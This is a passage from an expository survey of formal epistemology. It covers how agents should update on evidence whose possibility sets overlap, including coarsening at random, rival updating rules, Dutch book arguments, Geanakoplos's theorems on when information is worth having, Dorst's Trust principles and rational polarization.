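More generally, let q be the probability that the host opens c when the car is behind b. After he opens c, the probability of b is q/(1 + q). After he opens a, it is (1 − q)/(2 − q). When q is 1/2, both are 1/3. When q is 1, they are 1/2 and 0. The problem is then the same as the overlap example, in which b always produces the evidence "not c".

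Statisticians call the condition under which face-value updating is right **coarsening at random**: for each piece of evidence e, the chance of receiving e is the same at every state compatible with e. To see why it matters, write μ for the prior and T_e for the event that e is the agent's total evidence. If evidence is always true, Bayes' rule gives, for any state w in e,

μ(w | T_e) = μ(w) μ(T_e | w) / Σ μ(v) μ(T_e | v),

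where the sum runs over the states v in e. If μ(T_e | v) is the same for all of them, it cancels, and what remains is μ(w | e). Otherwise, receiving e is itself evidence about which of those states is the true one.

| Case | Evidence | Chance of receiving it at each compatible state | Condition holds? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monty Hall, fair host | "not c" | 1 at a, 1/2 at b | no |
| Host opens a or c at random and happens not to reveal the car | "not c" | 1/2 at a, 1/2 at b | yes |
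| Overlap | "not c" | 1 at a, 1 at b | yes |
| Overlap | "not a" | 0 at b, 1 at c | no |
| Silent signal | nothing | 0 at a, 1 at b | no |
| Three cups | "not cup 1" | 3/14 at cup 2, 3/14 at cup 3 | yes |

The last row shows why the three-cups player's probabilities average correctly even though the possible pieces of evidence overlap. The player's evidence depends partly on a chance process that is symmetric across the cups. A possibility function doesn't allow this, because each state fixes the evidence. At w the agent receives the evidence P(w) with probability 1, so the condition requires it to receive the same evidence at every other state in P(w). If the truth axiom also holds, P must be a partition. So when P satisfies the truth axiom but is not a partition, face-value updating always ignores something that receiving the evidence would reveal.

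People often don't know how their evidence reaches them. If the contestant knows nothing about q, then after the host opens c, the probability of b could be anything from 0 to 1/2. *Inertial Updating with General Information* (2025) proves much more generally that almost any change of belief is consistent with Bayes' rule if we may interpret information as a message from an unknown process. Calling an update Bayesian therefore means little unless we specify the process the agent has in mind.

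The contestant in the Monty Hall problem can see which door the host opened, while an externalist's agent may be unable to tell which evidence it has. Coarsening at random shows what such an agent is missing, but not that it could do better.

### Conditioning on having learned it

The most accurate plan would be to believe every truth and no falsehoods. Nobody can follow that plan, so any argument that a rule is the best plan depends on which plans the agent can choose from, and much of the dispute is about which plans those are.

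Matthias Hild and Miriam Schoenfield propose that an agent who learns e should condition on the fact that e is what it learned:

μ_e(A) = μ(A | T_e),

where μ_e(A) is the new probability of A. In the overlap example, the agent learns "not c" at a and b, so b then gets 1/2. It learns "not a" only at c, so b then gets 0.

*A Logic of Uncertain Interpretation* (Bjorndahl, 2025) gives an everyday example. A friend looks at a fair coin and says "heads". You think there is a 60% chance that they are reporting accurately, a 20% chance that they would have said "heads" regardless, and a 20% chance that they would have said "tails" regardless. Taking the report at face value would make you certain of heads, but conditioning on the states in which your friend would have said "heads" gives heads a probability of 4/5.

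Schoenfield argues for the rule by showing that it has the highest expected accuracy among plans that assign one set of probabilities to each T_e. She assumes a strictly proper measure of accuracy, which means that anyone with coherent probabilities expects those probabilities to be more accurate than any alternative. For example, we can measure inaccuracy as the sum of the squared differences between the agent's probabilities and the truth, which is 1 for the true state and 0 for the others. In the overlap example, the expected error is 2/3 if the agent keeps its prior, 1/2 under face-value updating and 1/3 under this rule.

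The drawback is that the rule turns every case into a partition. An agent who conditions on T_e becomes certain of T_e, so it always knows what its evidence is. This is the refinement of P that defenders of partitions already recommended. According to *Just as Planned* (Zendejas Medina 2023), the rule requires agents to respond to information they do not have. At c, for example, the overlap agent has not ruled out b, but the rule requires it to assign b probability zero.

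### Planning for one's own mistakes

Gallow introduces his own rule with a parable. You are in a windowless room with numbered buttons and a screen that shows a number. Each button changes your probabilities in a way you chose beforehand, and you try to press the one that matches the screen. But the buttons are close together and your hands shake, so you sometimes press the wrong one without noticing. You can't control how often this happens.

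Let U_e be the event that the agent carries out the response it planned for e, whether or not e is what experience taught it. T_e is now the event that experience taught e and nothing more. Gallow's rule is

μ_e(A) = Σ μ(A | T_f) μ(T_f | U_e),

where the sum runs over every f that experience might have taught. The agent asks how likely each lesson is, given the response it has just made, and averages accordingly.

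We can apply this to the overlap example by supposing that the agent gives the wrong one of its two responses one time in five, whatever the state. When it responds as planned for "not c", there is an 8/9 chance that the lesson was "not c", so b gets probability 4/9. When it responds as planned for "not a", there is a 1/3 chance that the lesson was "not c", so b gets probability 1/6. The agent gives the first response 60% of the time, so the average probability of b is again 1/3. Gallow proves that his rule always preserves this average, so it never permits self-delusion.

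He also proves that his rule has the highest expected accuracy once we account for the chance of error. If the agent makes a mistake one time in five, the expected squared error is about 0.56 under his rule. It is about 0.63 for an equally error-prone agent who tries to follow either face-value updating or Hild and Schoenfield's rule.

The clumsy agent never becomes certain of "not c" or of "not a", since it might have responded wrongly in either direction. In other cases the rule itself produces overlapping possibility sets. Gallow describes a clock with four positions, where you respond correctly 80% of the time and otherwise respond as if the hand were at one of the two neighbouring positions. After responding to 2, you give 2 a probability of 80% and 1 and 3 a probability of 10% each, so you are certain only that the hand is not at 4. The same happens at the other positions, so your possibility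 sets overlap even though experience teaches you the exact position of the hand.

Sometimes the agent doesn't become certain of anything. In dim light, a cloth that looks blue might leave you 70% confident that it is blue, 20% that it is violet and 10% that it is green. Richard Jeffrey devised a rule for cases like this in the 1960s. Under this rule, experience directly changes the probabilities of the colours. Gallow's rule gives the same result, and explains the new probabilities by how often you mistake one colour for another.

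Zendejas Medina objects that Gallow's rule allows for externalism only by treating the agent as fallible. If the agent knows that it will carry out its plan correctly, the rule reduces to Hild and Schoenfield's, and the agent is always certain of its evidence. But a typical externalist thinks that even a flawless reasoner who sees a wall under a red lamp may be unsure what their evidence is. Gallow would answer that if externalism is true, it is true because we should sometimes expect to update contrary to plan. He admits that he has no advice for someone who might adopt probabilities they hadn't planned to adopt in any circumstance.

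### Updating without evidence

In *Updating without evidence*, Isaacs and Russell (2023) drop the assumption that the agent must learn something with certainty. They describe the agent by how its beliefs respond to the world. As Schwarz explains in *Isaacs and Russell on updating without evidence*, an update rule in their sense assigns a probability function to each state. An agent that plans to follow the rule in effect guesses which state is actual and adopts the probability function the rule assigns to that state. The best plan is the one with the highest expected accuracy among those the agent can carry out in this way.

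If the true state determines the guess, the best plan is to condition on the event G that the agent makes the guess it has in fact made:

μ_G(A) = μ(A | G).

If the overlap agent guesses the same thing at a and b and something else at c, it gives b a probability of 1/2 after the first guess and 0 after the second, as under Hild and Schoenfield's rule. If b instead leads to either guess with equal probability, conditioning on the guess leaves b's probability at 1/3 in both cases, because the agent is like a contestant facing a fair host. How the agent should update therefore depends not only on the possibility function but also on how reliably the agent can make its beliefs differ from one state to another.

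Schwarz illustrates the approach with the café case, in which you always recognise your friend but may mistake a stranger for her. Suppose your friend and a stranger are equally likely to walk in, and you mistake half of all strangers for your friend. You should then be 2/3 confident that it is your friend if the person looks like her, and certain that it is a stranger otherwise. Face-value updating would instead make you certain when your friend walks in and leave you unsure when a stranger does.

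Schwarz accepts much of this but does not find the guesses helpful. Conditioning on evidence does not seem to him to involve guessing which state is actual, and he sees no reason why every available plan should depend on the same guess. He also observes that the result does not fit very well with Williamson's externalism, which helps to motivate it. For Williamson, someone who recognises a friend knows who it is and may be certain, even if the same disposition would have misled them about a stranger. Isaacs and Russell instead weigh the good and bad cases by their prior probabilities, whichever is actual.

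They also consider an agent who can only give a particular event a probability of 0, 1/2 or 1. This agent's best plan depends on how we measure accuracy, but it is not to condition on the evidence. Schwarz replies that if the evidence supports 0.8, all three options are wrong, even if one is the best this agent can do. Imperfect eyesight is different because it is not a failure of rationality.

### A defence of face-value updating

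Zendejas Medina argues that externalists can keep the original rule,

μ_e(A) = μ(A | e),

if they think more carefully about when a plan binds the person who made it. A poker player decides before the last card that she should raise if she ends up with the best hand. She does end up with it, but she cannot see the other hands and has good reason to think she is losing. Nobody would say that she must raise, because she has not learned that the condition of her plan holds.

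Someone can learn e without learning that e is the whole of their evidence. Zendejas Medina holds that such a person need not carry out a plan that begins "if e is what I learn". On this view, they must follow the best plan for the case in which e is true, since e is exactly what they have learned. To compare two such plans, we can suppose that the agent would do the same thing under both if e were false. Those outcomes cancel, so we only need to compare the expected accuracy of each plan given e. By strict propriety, the best plan is to adopt μ(A | e) as one's credence in A. A parallel argument that uses bets instead of accuracy leads to the same rule.

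Plans that are each best on their own may not be best together. In the overlap example, the best plan for "not a" gives b and c equal weight. But the agent never learns "not a" at b, so it never carries out this plan there. At c, it therefore accepts a less accurate belief in exchange for accuracy at b that it never gets. Because the conditions "not a" and "not c" overlap, the two plans do not combine into a single plan for what to do in each state.

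Zendejas Medina replies that the two rules answer different questions. Hild and Schoenfield ask how best to respond to having learned e, while face-value updating is the best response to e's being true. The second is closer to what we mean by evidential support. For example, the fact that it is raining hardly supports the claim that you have evidence about the weather, although learning that it is raining guarantees that you have some.

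This is a good reason to doubt that an agent must condition on facts it has not learned. But it doesn't remove the foreseeable rise, because the agent still ends up assigning b probability 1/2 in every state. Someone who could set up Salow's experiment could still plan to become nearly certain of being popular. An externalist who follows Zendejas Medina therefore needs to explain why such experiments are impossible, or why a rational person may take part in them.

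### Dutch books

A Dutch book is a set of bets that an agent will accept and that together guarantee the agent a loss. The philosopher David Lewis used a series of such bets to defend conditioning. If the possible pieces of evidence form a partition, a bookmaker who knows no more than the agent can exploit any planned way of updating except conditioning on the evidence.

With overlapping evidence, conditioning itself makes an agent exploitable. In the overlap example, suppose a ticket pays $1 at b. The agent will sell it for 1/3 of a dollar before updating and buy it back for 1/2 afterwards, so it loses 1/6 of a dollar in every state. The bookmaker makes the same two offers in every state, so he doesn't need to know which evidence the agent received.

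In *Diachronic Dutch Books & Evidential Import*, Gallow uses an experiment with the same structure to show that this undermines Lewis's argument. An object is a green cube, a green sphere or a blue sphere. Someone who will learn its colour faces a partition, so by Lewis's argument they must condition on "green" if that is what they learn. Likewise, someone who will learn its shape must condition on "sphere" if that is what they learn. A third person knows that they will learn either that the object is green or that it is a sphere. If the right response depends only on the prior and the evidence, this person must also condition on whichever they learn. The bookmaker can then exploit them by betting on a green sphere.

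So we must either allow rational people to be exploitable or accept that the meaning of a piece of evidence depends on what else one might have learned. The Monty Hall problem makes the second option look natural, since you learn more from the host opening door c if he could have opened door a instead. Williamson takes the first option, holding that a perfectly rational believer may still make a losing series of bets over time.

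What the bookmaker may do also matters. Zollman and Dorst (2024), in *Reflection, Introspection, and Book*, consider an agent with the silent-signal structure who learns that a coin landed heads if it did, and otherwise keeps a credence of 1/2 in heads. In their first version, the agent posts a price each day for a ticket that pays $1 on heads. The bookmaker buys one ticket for 50 cents. If the price is still 50 cents the next day, he knows that the coin landed tails, and he sells two tickets back. If the price is $1, he keeps his ticket and collects the $1 payout. Either way he makes 50 cents.

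But the agent can see its own price and draw the same conclusion. If it does, it avoids the trap, but only by becoming certain of tails, so it stops being a silent-signal agent as soon as it acts. In a second version, the bookmaker offers a small test bet to see whether the agent takes it, and the agent can again learn from its own response.

In the third version, the bookmaker must fix both days' bets in advance, and so cannot make this agent lose on both heads and tails. Any bet the agent accepts on the first day has payoffs for heads and tails that add up to at least zero. The same is true of any bet it accepts on the second day after tails, because its probabilities have not changed. After heads, it knows the result and accepts only bets that do not lose. The agent in the overlap example can still be exploited in this version, because the two trades that exploit it were fixed from the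 start.

An abstract published by the Jowett Society (2018) reports a stricter result. An updating plan is safe from every Dutch book of the relevant kind if and only if it leaves the agent certain of its evidence and does not allow biased inquiry. Zollman and Dorst's third bookmaker is weaker, so an agent that meets neither condition can avoid being Dutch-booked by him. They suggest that externalists who want lasting uncertainty about one's own probabilities should also suppose that those probabilities guide action unreliably. Otherwise the agent could learn what it believes just by placing a bet.

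### Learning more than once

When agents learn in several stages, it helps to specify when they know something. Negative introspection is about whether an agent knows, at a given time, what it does not know at that time. An agent without it can still find out later what it did not know before. For example, the overlap agent's possibility sets overlap at the first stage, but if it later discovers what its evidence was, they form the partition {a, b}, {c} at the second.

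Times also matter because a true statement can become false when someone hears it. Suppose we tell the silent-signal agent at b, "The state is b and you do not know it." This is true when we say it, but the agent then knows that the state is b. *The Sources of Unknowability and Self-refutation in Epistemic and Dynamic Epistemic Logic* (2026) calls such statements self-refuting. "You did not know it at noon" stays true after the agent hears it, so an agent that learns repeatedly should remember when each thing it learned was true.

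In these examples the agent never has to retract a belief. If the truth axiom holds, true information never rules out the true state, so the agent always has at least one possibility left.

A mistaken agent has no such guarantee. In the mistaken-belief example, P(b) = {a}. If we tell the agent at b that the state is not a, and it removes a, no states remain. It then "knows" every event. *The Ditmarsch Tale of Wonders* (2011) uses a similar case to show that truthful announcements can turn a KD45 model into one that is no longer KD45. The updated model still satisfies both introspection axioms but violates consistency. The agent's beliefs stay consistent only if what it hears is true in at least one state that it considers possible.

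Probabilities do not help, because the agent gives b a probability of zero and conditioning on {b} would mean dividing zero by zero. The agent could go back to its original prior, if that prior gave b a positive probability, and condition on {b} from there. But it would then lose everything else it had come to believe, including beliefs that the news gives it no reason to doubt.

Theories of belief revision add a ranking of states. *Simplicial Semantics for Belief Revision* (2026), for example, treats some states as nearer to each other than others, so that when an announcement contradicts an agent's beliefs, the agent can move to nearby states that fit it. Suppose that Fred is sure that his son takes no drugs, but finds it more plausible that his son has tried them once than that he takes them every day. When Fred learns that his son has taken drugs, he comes to believe that his son has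 tried them once. Another father might be equally sure at the start but find daily use more plausible than a single try. The two fathers have the same possibility function P until they hear the news, so P does not determine how either will respond to it.

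## Whether more information still helps

If information comes as a partition and costs nothing, using it never makes decisions worse on average. The statistician I. J. Good gave the best-known proof in 1967. Suppose an agent must choose one action, and each action's payoff depends on the state. With no information, the agent picks the action with the highest expected payoff over all the states. If it first learns which cell of the partition contains the true state, it can keep that action or switch to one with a higher expected payoff in that cell. Its overall expected payoff is the average of its expected payoffs in the cells, weighted by their probabilities, so switching in this way cannot lower it.

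For example, suppose a and b are equally likely, and a bet wins 1 at a and loses 2 at b. An agent with no information declines and gets 0. An agent that always learns the state accepts at a and declines at b, and gets 1/2 on average.

The same argument shows that a finer partition is never worse than a coarser one. Weatherson (2026), in *Deference and Infinite Frames*, credits the statistician David Blackwell with a converse: if partition A is not at least as fine as partition B, then B gives a better result for some prior and some choice of actions.

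Good's proof uses two properties of partitions. Cells do not overlap, so the proof counts each state's payoff only once. The agent also has the same information throughout a cell, so if it chooses an action because that action would do well at some state in the cell, it also takes the action at that state. Without a partition, either property can fail.

### Three bets

Geanakoplos gives three examples in which an agent can accept or decline a bet, and declining pays 0. An agent with no information would decline all three.

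In the first example, the agent has a different possibility set at each of three states:

| State | Prior | Possibility set | Bet pays | Expected payoff given that set | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 2/7 | {a, b} | −1 | 1/5 | accept |
| b | 3/7 | {b} | 1 | 1 | accept |
| c | 2/7 | {b, c} | −1 | 1/5 | accept |

The agent always accepts, and its average payoff is −2/7 + 3/7 − 2/7 = −1/7. It would do better with no information. Truth and positive introspection hold, but the sets are not nested, since {a, b} and {b, c} share only b. The agent bets at all three states because it considers b possible at each of them, but it wins only at b.

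The example of the agent that disregards bad news has the same structure if we leave out the state with two bad reports. Let b be the state with two good reports, and let a and c be the states with one good report each. In a and c, the agent ignores the bad report, so it thinks that both reports may have been good and bets accordingly.

The second example uses the possibility function that was nested but lacked positive introspection:

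| State | Prior | Possibility set | Bet pays | Expected payoff given that set | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1/3 | {a, b, c} | −2 | −1/3 | decline |
| b | 1/3 | {b, c} | −2 | 1/2 | accept |
| c | 1/3 | {a, b, c} | 3 | −1/3 | decline |

Here the agent accepts only at b, where it loses 2, so its average payoff is −2/3. It accepts because it thinks it might be at c, where accepting would win 3, even though it would decline if it were at c.

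In the third example, the silent-signal agent is offered the bet that wins 1 at a and loses 2 at b. It accepts only at a, so it averages 1/2, as much as an agent that always knows the state. If the bet loses only 1 at b, the agent is indifferent there and may accept. If it does, its average falls to 0, which is still no worse than having no information.

### When finer information is safe

Geanakoplos's Theorem 1 explains why only the third agent is safe. Suppose P satisfies truth, positive introspection and nestedness, and Q is a partition coarser than P, meaning that P(w) lies inside Q(w) at every state w. Then for any prior, actions and payoffs, an agent with P does at least as well on average as an agent with Q. If P violates any of the three conditions, an agent with P does strictly worse in some decision problem than an agent with some coarser partition. The first two examples show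 this for nestedness and positive introspection. The mistaken-belief agent shows it for truth. It is always sure of a, so it accepts the third bet in both states and loses 1/2 on average.

The proof is by induction on the number of states. It is enough to compare the agent with one that has no information, because each P(w) lies inside a cell of Q and we can treat each cell as a separate problem. If there is only one state, the two agents do equally well. Now suppose the theorem holds for every smaller number of states, and divide the states into three groups:

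- S contains the states at which the agent learns nothing, so that its possibility set includes every state.
- R is the largest possibility set that leaves something out.
- T contains all the other states.

By positive introspection, the agent's possibility set at any state in R lies inside R. Now take a state w in T. By truth, P(w) contains w, so it does not lie inside R. P(w) also cannot contain R, because it would then be larger than R and still leave out some state. By nestedness, P(w) and R are therefore disjoint. P(w) contains no state from S, since by positive introspection it would then include every state. So P(w) lies inside T.

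R and T are now smaller problems of the same kind. By assumption, the agent does at least as well in each as it would by taking any single action throughout. In S it has no information, so it does what an uninformed agent would do. The agent therefore does at least as well as the uninformed agent across the three groups combined.

Geanakoplos also restates the result in terms of mistaken priors, which is how Dekel and Gul prefer to describe such agents. Each state now specifies both the condition of the ozone layer and whether the scientists notice gamma rays. The state "decaying, but no gamma rays" has probability zero, but scientists who notice nothing act as if it were as likely as "intact, and no gamma rays". Theorem 1 implies that they do at least as well with this wrong prior and their signal as they would with the right prior and no signal.

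The theorem compares P only with a partition. Weatherson shows that this restriction is essential by comparing two possibility functions that both satisfy all three conditions. The states are equally likely:

| State | Bet pays | Finer information | Choice | Coarser information | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 3 | {a, c} | decline | {a, b, c} | accept |
| b | 9 | {b} | accept | {b, c} | accept |
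| c | −6 | {c} | decline | {c} | decline |
| Average payoff | | | 3 | | 4 |

At a, the finer information rules out b, where the bet pays most, but not c, where it loses, so the agent turns down a bet that it would have won. An agent that meets all three conditions will therefore not be made worse off by learning more if it starts from a partition, but it can be if its initial information is already non-partitional.

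### An agent that knows what it is doing

In Geanakoplos's phrase, the agent in the second example does not know what it is doing. An agent always knows what it is doing if, at every state, it would take the same action at all the states it considers possible. His Theorem 4 shows that such an agent needs much less than nestedness and positive introspection.

The weaker condition is positive balancedness. An event is self-evident if the agent knows it whenever it occurs. P is balanced if, for every self-evident event E, we can give each possibility set a weight so that the weights of the sets containing any given state add up to 1 if the state is in E and 0 otherwise. P is positively balanced if we can do this without negative weights. A partition is positively balanced, since we can give each cell in E a weight of 1 and every other cell a weight of 0. Any nested possibility function that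 satisfies truth is also positively balanced.

In the first example, {a, b} is the only set containing a, and {b, c} is the only set containing c, so each must have a weight of 1. Together they give b a total of 2, so {b} must have a weight of −1. This possibility function is therefore balanced but not positively balanced.

Theorem 4 states that if P satisfies truth and positive balancedness, and the agent always knows what it is doing, then the agent does at least as well as it would with any coarser partition. To see why, let E be the set of states at which the agent takes some action x. E is self-evident because the agent always knows what it is doing. For each possibility set inside E, x has at least as high an expected payoff as any other action y. If we multiply each of these comparisons by the weight of its set and add them up, every state in E counts exactly once, so x is also at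 least as good as y over E as a whole. The argument requires nonnegative weights because a negative weight would reverse a comparison.

The agent therefore acts like one whose information is a partition, with one cell for each action it takes, so Good's result applies to it. It could forget everything except what it needs to carry out its plan and still choose the same plan. As in Theorem 1, the conditions on P are necessary, because if truth or positive balancedness fails, the result reverses in some decision problem.

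Each losing agent in the first two examples fails one of these conditions. The first agent always accepts, so it knows what it is doing, but its possibility function is not positively balanced. The second agent's possibility function is positively balanced, because {a, b, c} is one of its possibility sets and its only non-empty self-evident event, but the agent does not know what it is doing.

Geanakoplos connects the theorem to the sure-thing principle, a rule of decision theory. If you would choose the same action on learning E as on learning F, and the two events cannot both occur, you should also choose it when you learn that one of them has occurred but not which. His generalised version allows the events to overlap if positive weights can balance them. He concedes that an agent that makes mistakes with its information may not always know what it is doing, which limits how often the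 theorem will apply.

### Trusting evidence without being sure what it supports

The rational people that evidence externalists describe understand P but may be unsure which possibility set they have, so they can ask whether their own evidence is worth following. Dekel and Gul's objection that a non-partitional agent's average payoff means nothing to the agent therefore does not apply to them.

One demanding answer is Reflection, Dorst's name for a stronger version of the reflection principle. If you learn that your evidence supports a probability of t for some proposition, your probability for it should be t. The silent-signal agent cannot obey this principle, even though it sounds obvious. At b, the agent's evidence supports a probability of 1/2 for a. But if the agent learned this, it could infer that it was at b, and its probability for a should then be 0.

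The problem arises whenever your evidence supports opinions that include some doubt about whether they are the ones it supports. If you learned that they were, you would no longer have that doubt. But even then, Reflection requires you to adopt those opinions, including the doubt. You can therefore obey Reflection only if you are certain that your evidence leaves no room for doubt about what it supports.

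Dorst's weaker principle, Trust, replaces "exactly t" with "at least t". If you learn that your evidence supports a probability of at least t for a proposition, your own probability for it should be at least t. Learning the exact figure can count against a proposition, as it did for the silent-signal agent, but learning that the figure is at least t cannot, as long as evidence tends to support truths more strongly than falsehoods. Trust must also hold after you learn anything else, with "your evidence" including what you have learned.

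Dorst compares Trust with a version of Good's result that he calls Value. According to Value, whatever decision you face, you should expect to do at least as well by taking the option your evidence supports as by taking any particular option you could name now. This applies both to evidence you could gather for free and to evidence you already have, if you are unsure what it supports. Dorst proves that Value always implies Trust, and that the two are equivalent when a rational person's probabilities come from conditioning a known prior on P(w).

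As an example of what Trust allows, suppose you think states a and b are equally likely, and you can consult an expert whose probability for a is 0.9 at a and 0.2 at b. For comparison, in a case from Dorst, Sybil and Phan know that exactly one of them has judged their shared evidence correctly, and each is 90% confident that the other has. Let a now be the state in which Sybil is right and b the state in which Phan is right.

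| Whose opinion? | Probability of a, at a | Probability of a, at b | Average | Even-money bet on the likelier state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The expert | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.55 | always wins |
| Whichever of Sybil and Phan is right | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.5 | always loses |

It is rational to let the expert bet for you, even though its probabilities do not average to your own. Reflection fails, because learning that the expert's probability for a was 0.9 would make you certain of a. Trust holds, because the expert always leans towards the truth. In the case of Sybil and Phan, the average is exactly right, but following the one who has judged the evidence correctly would lose you money every time. The right average is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for an opinion to be worth following.

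The same happens with the twelve-position clock, where the evidence about odd and even is always misleading. An agent that followed this evidence and bet at even money after each glance would lose every time, so it would do better not to look.

When probabilities come from a known prior, Trust holds at every state exactly when P satisfies positive introspection and the states the agent considers possible also satisfy truth and nestedness. These are nearly the conditions of Theorem 1. Dorst discovered that theorem only after he had arrived at Trust by another route. Here, though, the agent judges its evidence by its beliefs at its current state. The mistaken-belief agent satisfies Trust because it is certain of a and so expects to win the bet that it loses at b.

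### Two paintings

One could argue from these results that a rational person's possibility sets must be nested, because evidence is always worth having and this can be true only if the sets are nested. Weatherson reports that Williamson and the philosopher Nilanjan Das have criticised arguments of this kind.

In one objection, you look at two paintings. You can recognise a real painting, but you cannot tell that a fake is a fake. If only the first is real, you know that it is, but you leave open whether the second is too. If only the second is real, the reverse is true. As with the agent who disregards bad news, these two possibility sets overlap but are not nested, and someone can exploit you with a bet like the one in the first example.

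Dorst replies that this model is incoherent. If only the first painting is real, you are certain that if they aren't both real, only the first is. You also think that both may be real, so this conditional must be true in the state where both are. But if only the second painting is real, the same reasoning shows that the opposite conditional must be true in that state. Dorst therefore splits the state into several, depending on which painting you could identify more securely. The two possibility sets then contain different versions of it, so they no longer overlap.

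This makes the sets nested, but it relies on a close connection between what we believe on a supposition and which "if" statements we believe. It also seems odd that looking at two unrelated paintings should require any ranking between them. Someone who finds the original model natural may instead conclude that free evidence can sometimes do harm.

### Deferring to an expert

An expert need not share your prior or update by conditioning, and Trust is then too weak. Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues (2021), in *Deference Done Better*, give an example with three states, to which you assign probabilities 0.17, 0.56 and 0.27. A bet pays 29 at the first, −3 at the second and −13 at the third. The expert's opinions depend on the state:

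| True state | Expert's probabilities for the three states | Expert's estimate of the bet |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0.45, 0.10, 0.45 | 6.9 |
| Second | 0.15, 0.70, 0.15 | 0.3 |
| Third | 0.30, 0.10, 0.60 | 0.6 |

You satisfy Trust towards this expert. But you should not let the expert decide, because the expert will accept the bet whatever happens and you expect to lose 0.26 on it.

The solution is to apply the principle to estimates of any quantity, not just probabilities. Total Trust requires your estimate of a quantity to be at least t if you learn that the expert's estimate is at least t. The example violates this requirement because you already know that the expert expects the bet to pay at least 0.3, but you still expect it to lose. When there are finitely many states, you satisfy Total Trust towards the expert exactly when you would let the expert make any decision for you. This is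 also equivalent to expecting the expert's estimates to be more accurate than yours on every measure of accuracy in a broad class.

Dorst and colleagues also describe which experts deserve this. Each opinion the expert might have must be a mixture of the expert's other possible opinions and what the expert would think if told that this was their opinion. Your own opinion must be a mixture of the possible expert opinions. The 0.9 in the earlier example passes because it lies between 1, what the expert would think if told, and 0.2, the other possible opinion. Sybil's 0.1 fails because it is below both 1 and Phan's 0.9.

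Most real deference is limited to certain questions. You might let a weather forecaster decide whether you take an umbrella, but not whether you throw out old bananas. Dorst and colleagues leave open how some of their results carry over to deference on a single question.

### Infinitely many states

Weatherson shows that Theorem 1 and the equivalence between Total Trust and Value can fail when there are infinitely many states. Suppose a computer picks a number at random between 0 and 1. If it picks y, the agent learns only that the number is at least y. These possibility sets satisfy truth, positive introspection and nestedness. For every x from 0 to 1, the agent can choose a bet that pays x if the number is greater than x and loses 1 otherwise.

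An agent with no information does best to choose x = 0, which always pays 0. Now suppose the computer picks y and the agent learns that the number is at least y. The agent then prefers x = y, because the chance that the number is exactly y is zero, so this bet seems certain to pay y. The agent therefore loses 1, whichever number the computer picks.

In a second case, someone flips a fair coin until it lands tails. If this takes n flips, the expert learns only that it took at least n. For each positive whole number i, there is a bet that pays 2^i if there are more than i flips, and otherwise nothing. Each bet is worth 1 to you in advance. After learning that there were at least n flips, the expert regards bet n as no worse than any other. But if the expert always chooses bet n, you always get nothing, because there are exactly n flips. You satisfy Total Trust towards this expert, but Value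 fails.

The equivalence can also fail in the other direction. Suppose the expert instead learns that there were at most n flips, and learns nothing if the coin never lands tails. Value then holds, but Total Trust fails because of the case where the coin never lands tails, even though that case has probability zero.

Weatherson admits that these models are strange. The payoffs in the first case jump, and those in the second have no upper limit, which is known to cause paradoxes. He leaves open whether Theorem 1 holds for infinite models with continuous payoffs. But he doesn't think the fact that people are finite is enough reason to ignore infinite models. It is simpler to describe someone as thinking about a circle than about a thousand-sided polygon, and an infinite model of a scientist's beliefs may likewise be the better idealisation.

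### Evidence that shifts opinion predictably

By Theorem 1, the silent-signal agent's information is worth having, yet it raises the average probability of a from 1/2 to 3/4. Dorst argues in *Rational Polarization* (2023) that something similar helps explain why people's opinions drift apart. In 1961, the philosopher G. A. Cohen was choosing between Harvard and Oxford for graduate school. Most students at Oxford accepted a distinction between truths of meaning and truths of fact that most students at Harvard rejected. Cohen had no view, but once he had chosen a school, he could have predicted which way his opinion would move.

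Dorst wants evidence that predictably shifts your beliefs but that you should still be glad to have. If rational people always know what their evidence supports, no evidence does both, because information is worth having exactly when it produces no predictable shift. He therefore needs cases where they don't know, which he calls ambiguous evidence. Salow's recipe for convincing yourself that you are popular also predictably raises your confidence, but the evidence it gives you can cost you money.

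His main example is a word search. Haley has seven seconds to decide whether an English word fits a string such as P_A_ET ("planet" does). She knows that a fair coin determined the string, which has a solution if the coin landed heads and none if it landed tails. If there is a solution, she finds it half the time.

| Case | Chance | Probability of heads, standard model | Probability of heads, Dorst's model |
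|---|---|---|---|
| There is a word and she finds it | 1/4 | 1 | 1 |
| There is a word and she misses it | 1/4 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| There is no word | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Average | | 1/2 | about 0.58 |

In the standard model, Haley learns only whether she has found a word. Dorst thinks she should also respond to subtle hints that the string looks like a word, even if she can't be sure whether it does. If she misses a word, she should therefore become slightly more confident that there is one, but she can't tell whether her probability should be 1/3 or 2/3. Her probabilities are never less accurate than in the standard model, and sometimes more accurate. But her probability that there is a word rises further when there is one than it falls when there isn't, so on average it goes up.

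If Haley can always tell whether she has found a word, her possibility sets still form a partition, but she doesn't know how confident she should be, as in the example of the argument for a basic income. Rational polarisation is therefore possible whether or not possibility sets can overlap.

The small effects of single word searches can add up to a large one. Suppose Haley does 100 searches, each with its own coin. At the start she thinks the chance that more than half the coins will land heads is slightly below 50%. In a typical run she finds 25 words, misses 25, and has 50 strings with no solution. She should then expect about 58 heads and be about 97% confident that there were more than 50. She could have predicted this at the start, even though each search was worth doing to learn about its own coin. Dorst suggests that the same thing happens when people look for flaws in arguments they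 dislike, because they know what to think when they find a flaw but not when they fail to find one.

To test whether ambiguity changes real people's confidence, Dorst compares Haley with Thomas, whose string has a solution if the same coin lands tails. If Dorst is right, people in Haley's position should on average become more confident of heads, and people in Thomas's less confident, even though everyone knows how the strings were chosen. He reports an experiment that supports this prediction. The standard model predicts no average change in either group, so the result counts against it as a description of people. But the result doesn't show that the shift is rational. People who fail to lower their confidence that there is a solution when they find no word would shift in the same way, and the experiments on missing information suggest that many people make this kind of mistake.

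A post titled *Contra Kevin Dorst's Rational Polarization* denies that the shift is rational. Either Haley observes that the string looks like a word or she doesn't. If she has prior probabilities for every combination of what she might observe and whether there is a word, she can condition on what she observes, and the predictable shift disappears. The post accepts that real people may not do this, because keeping track of so many probabilities is hard, but considers the failure an error. It also criticizes Dorst's model because a string in it looks like a word exactly when there is one, which makes the hint indistinguishable from the answer. This is a reasonable criticism of the numbers, since any response to a perfect hint is bound to improve accuracy. Dorst replies to the main objection that it assumes people can always be certain what they have observed, which he denies.

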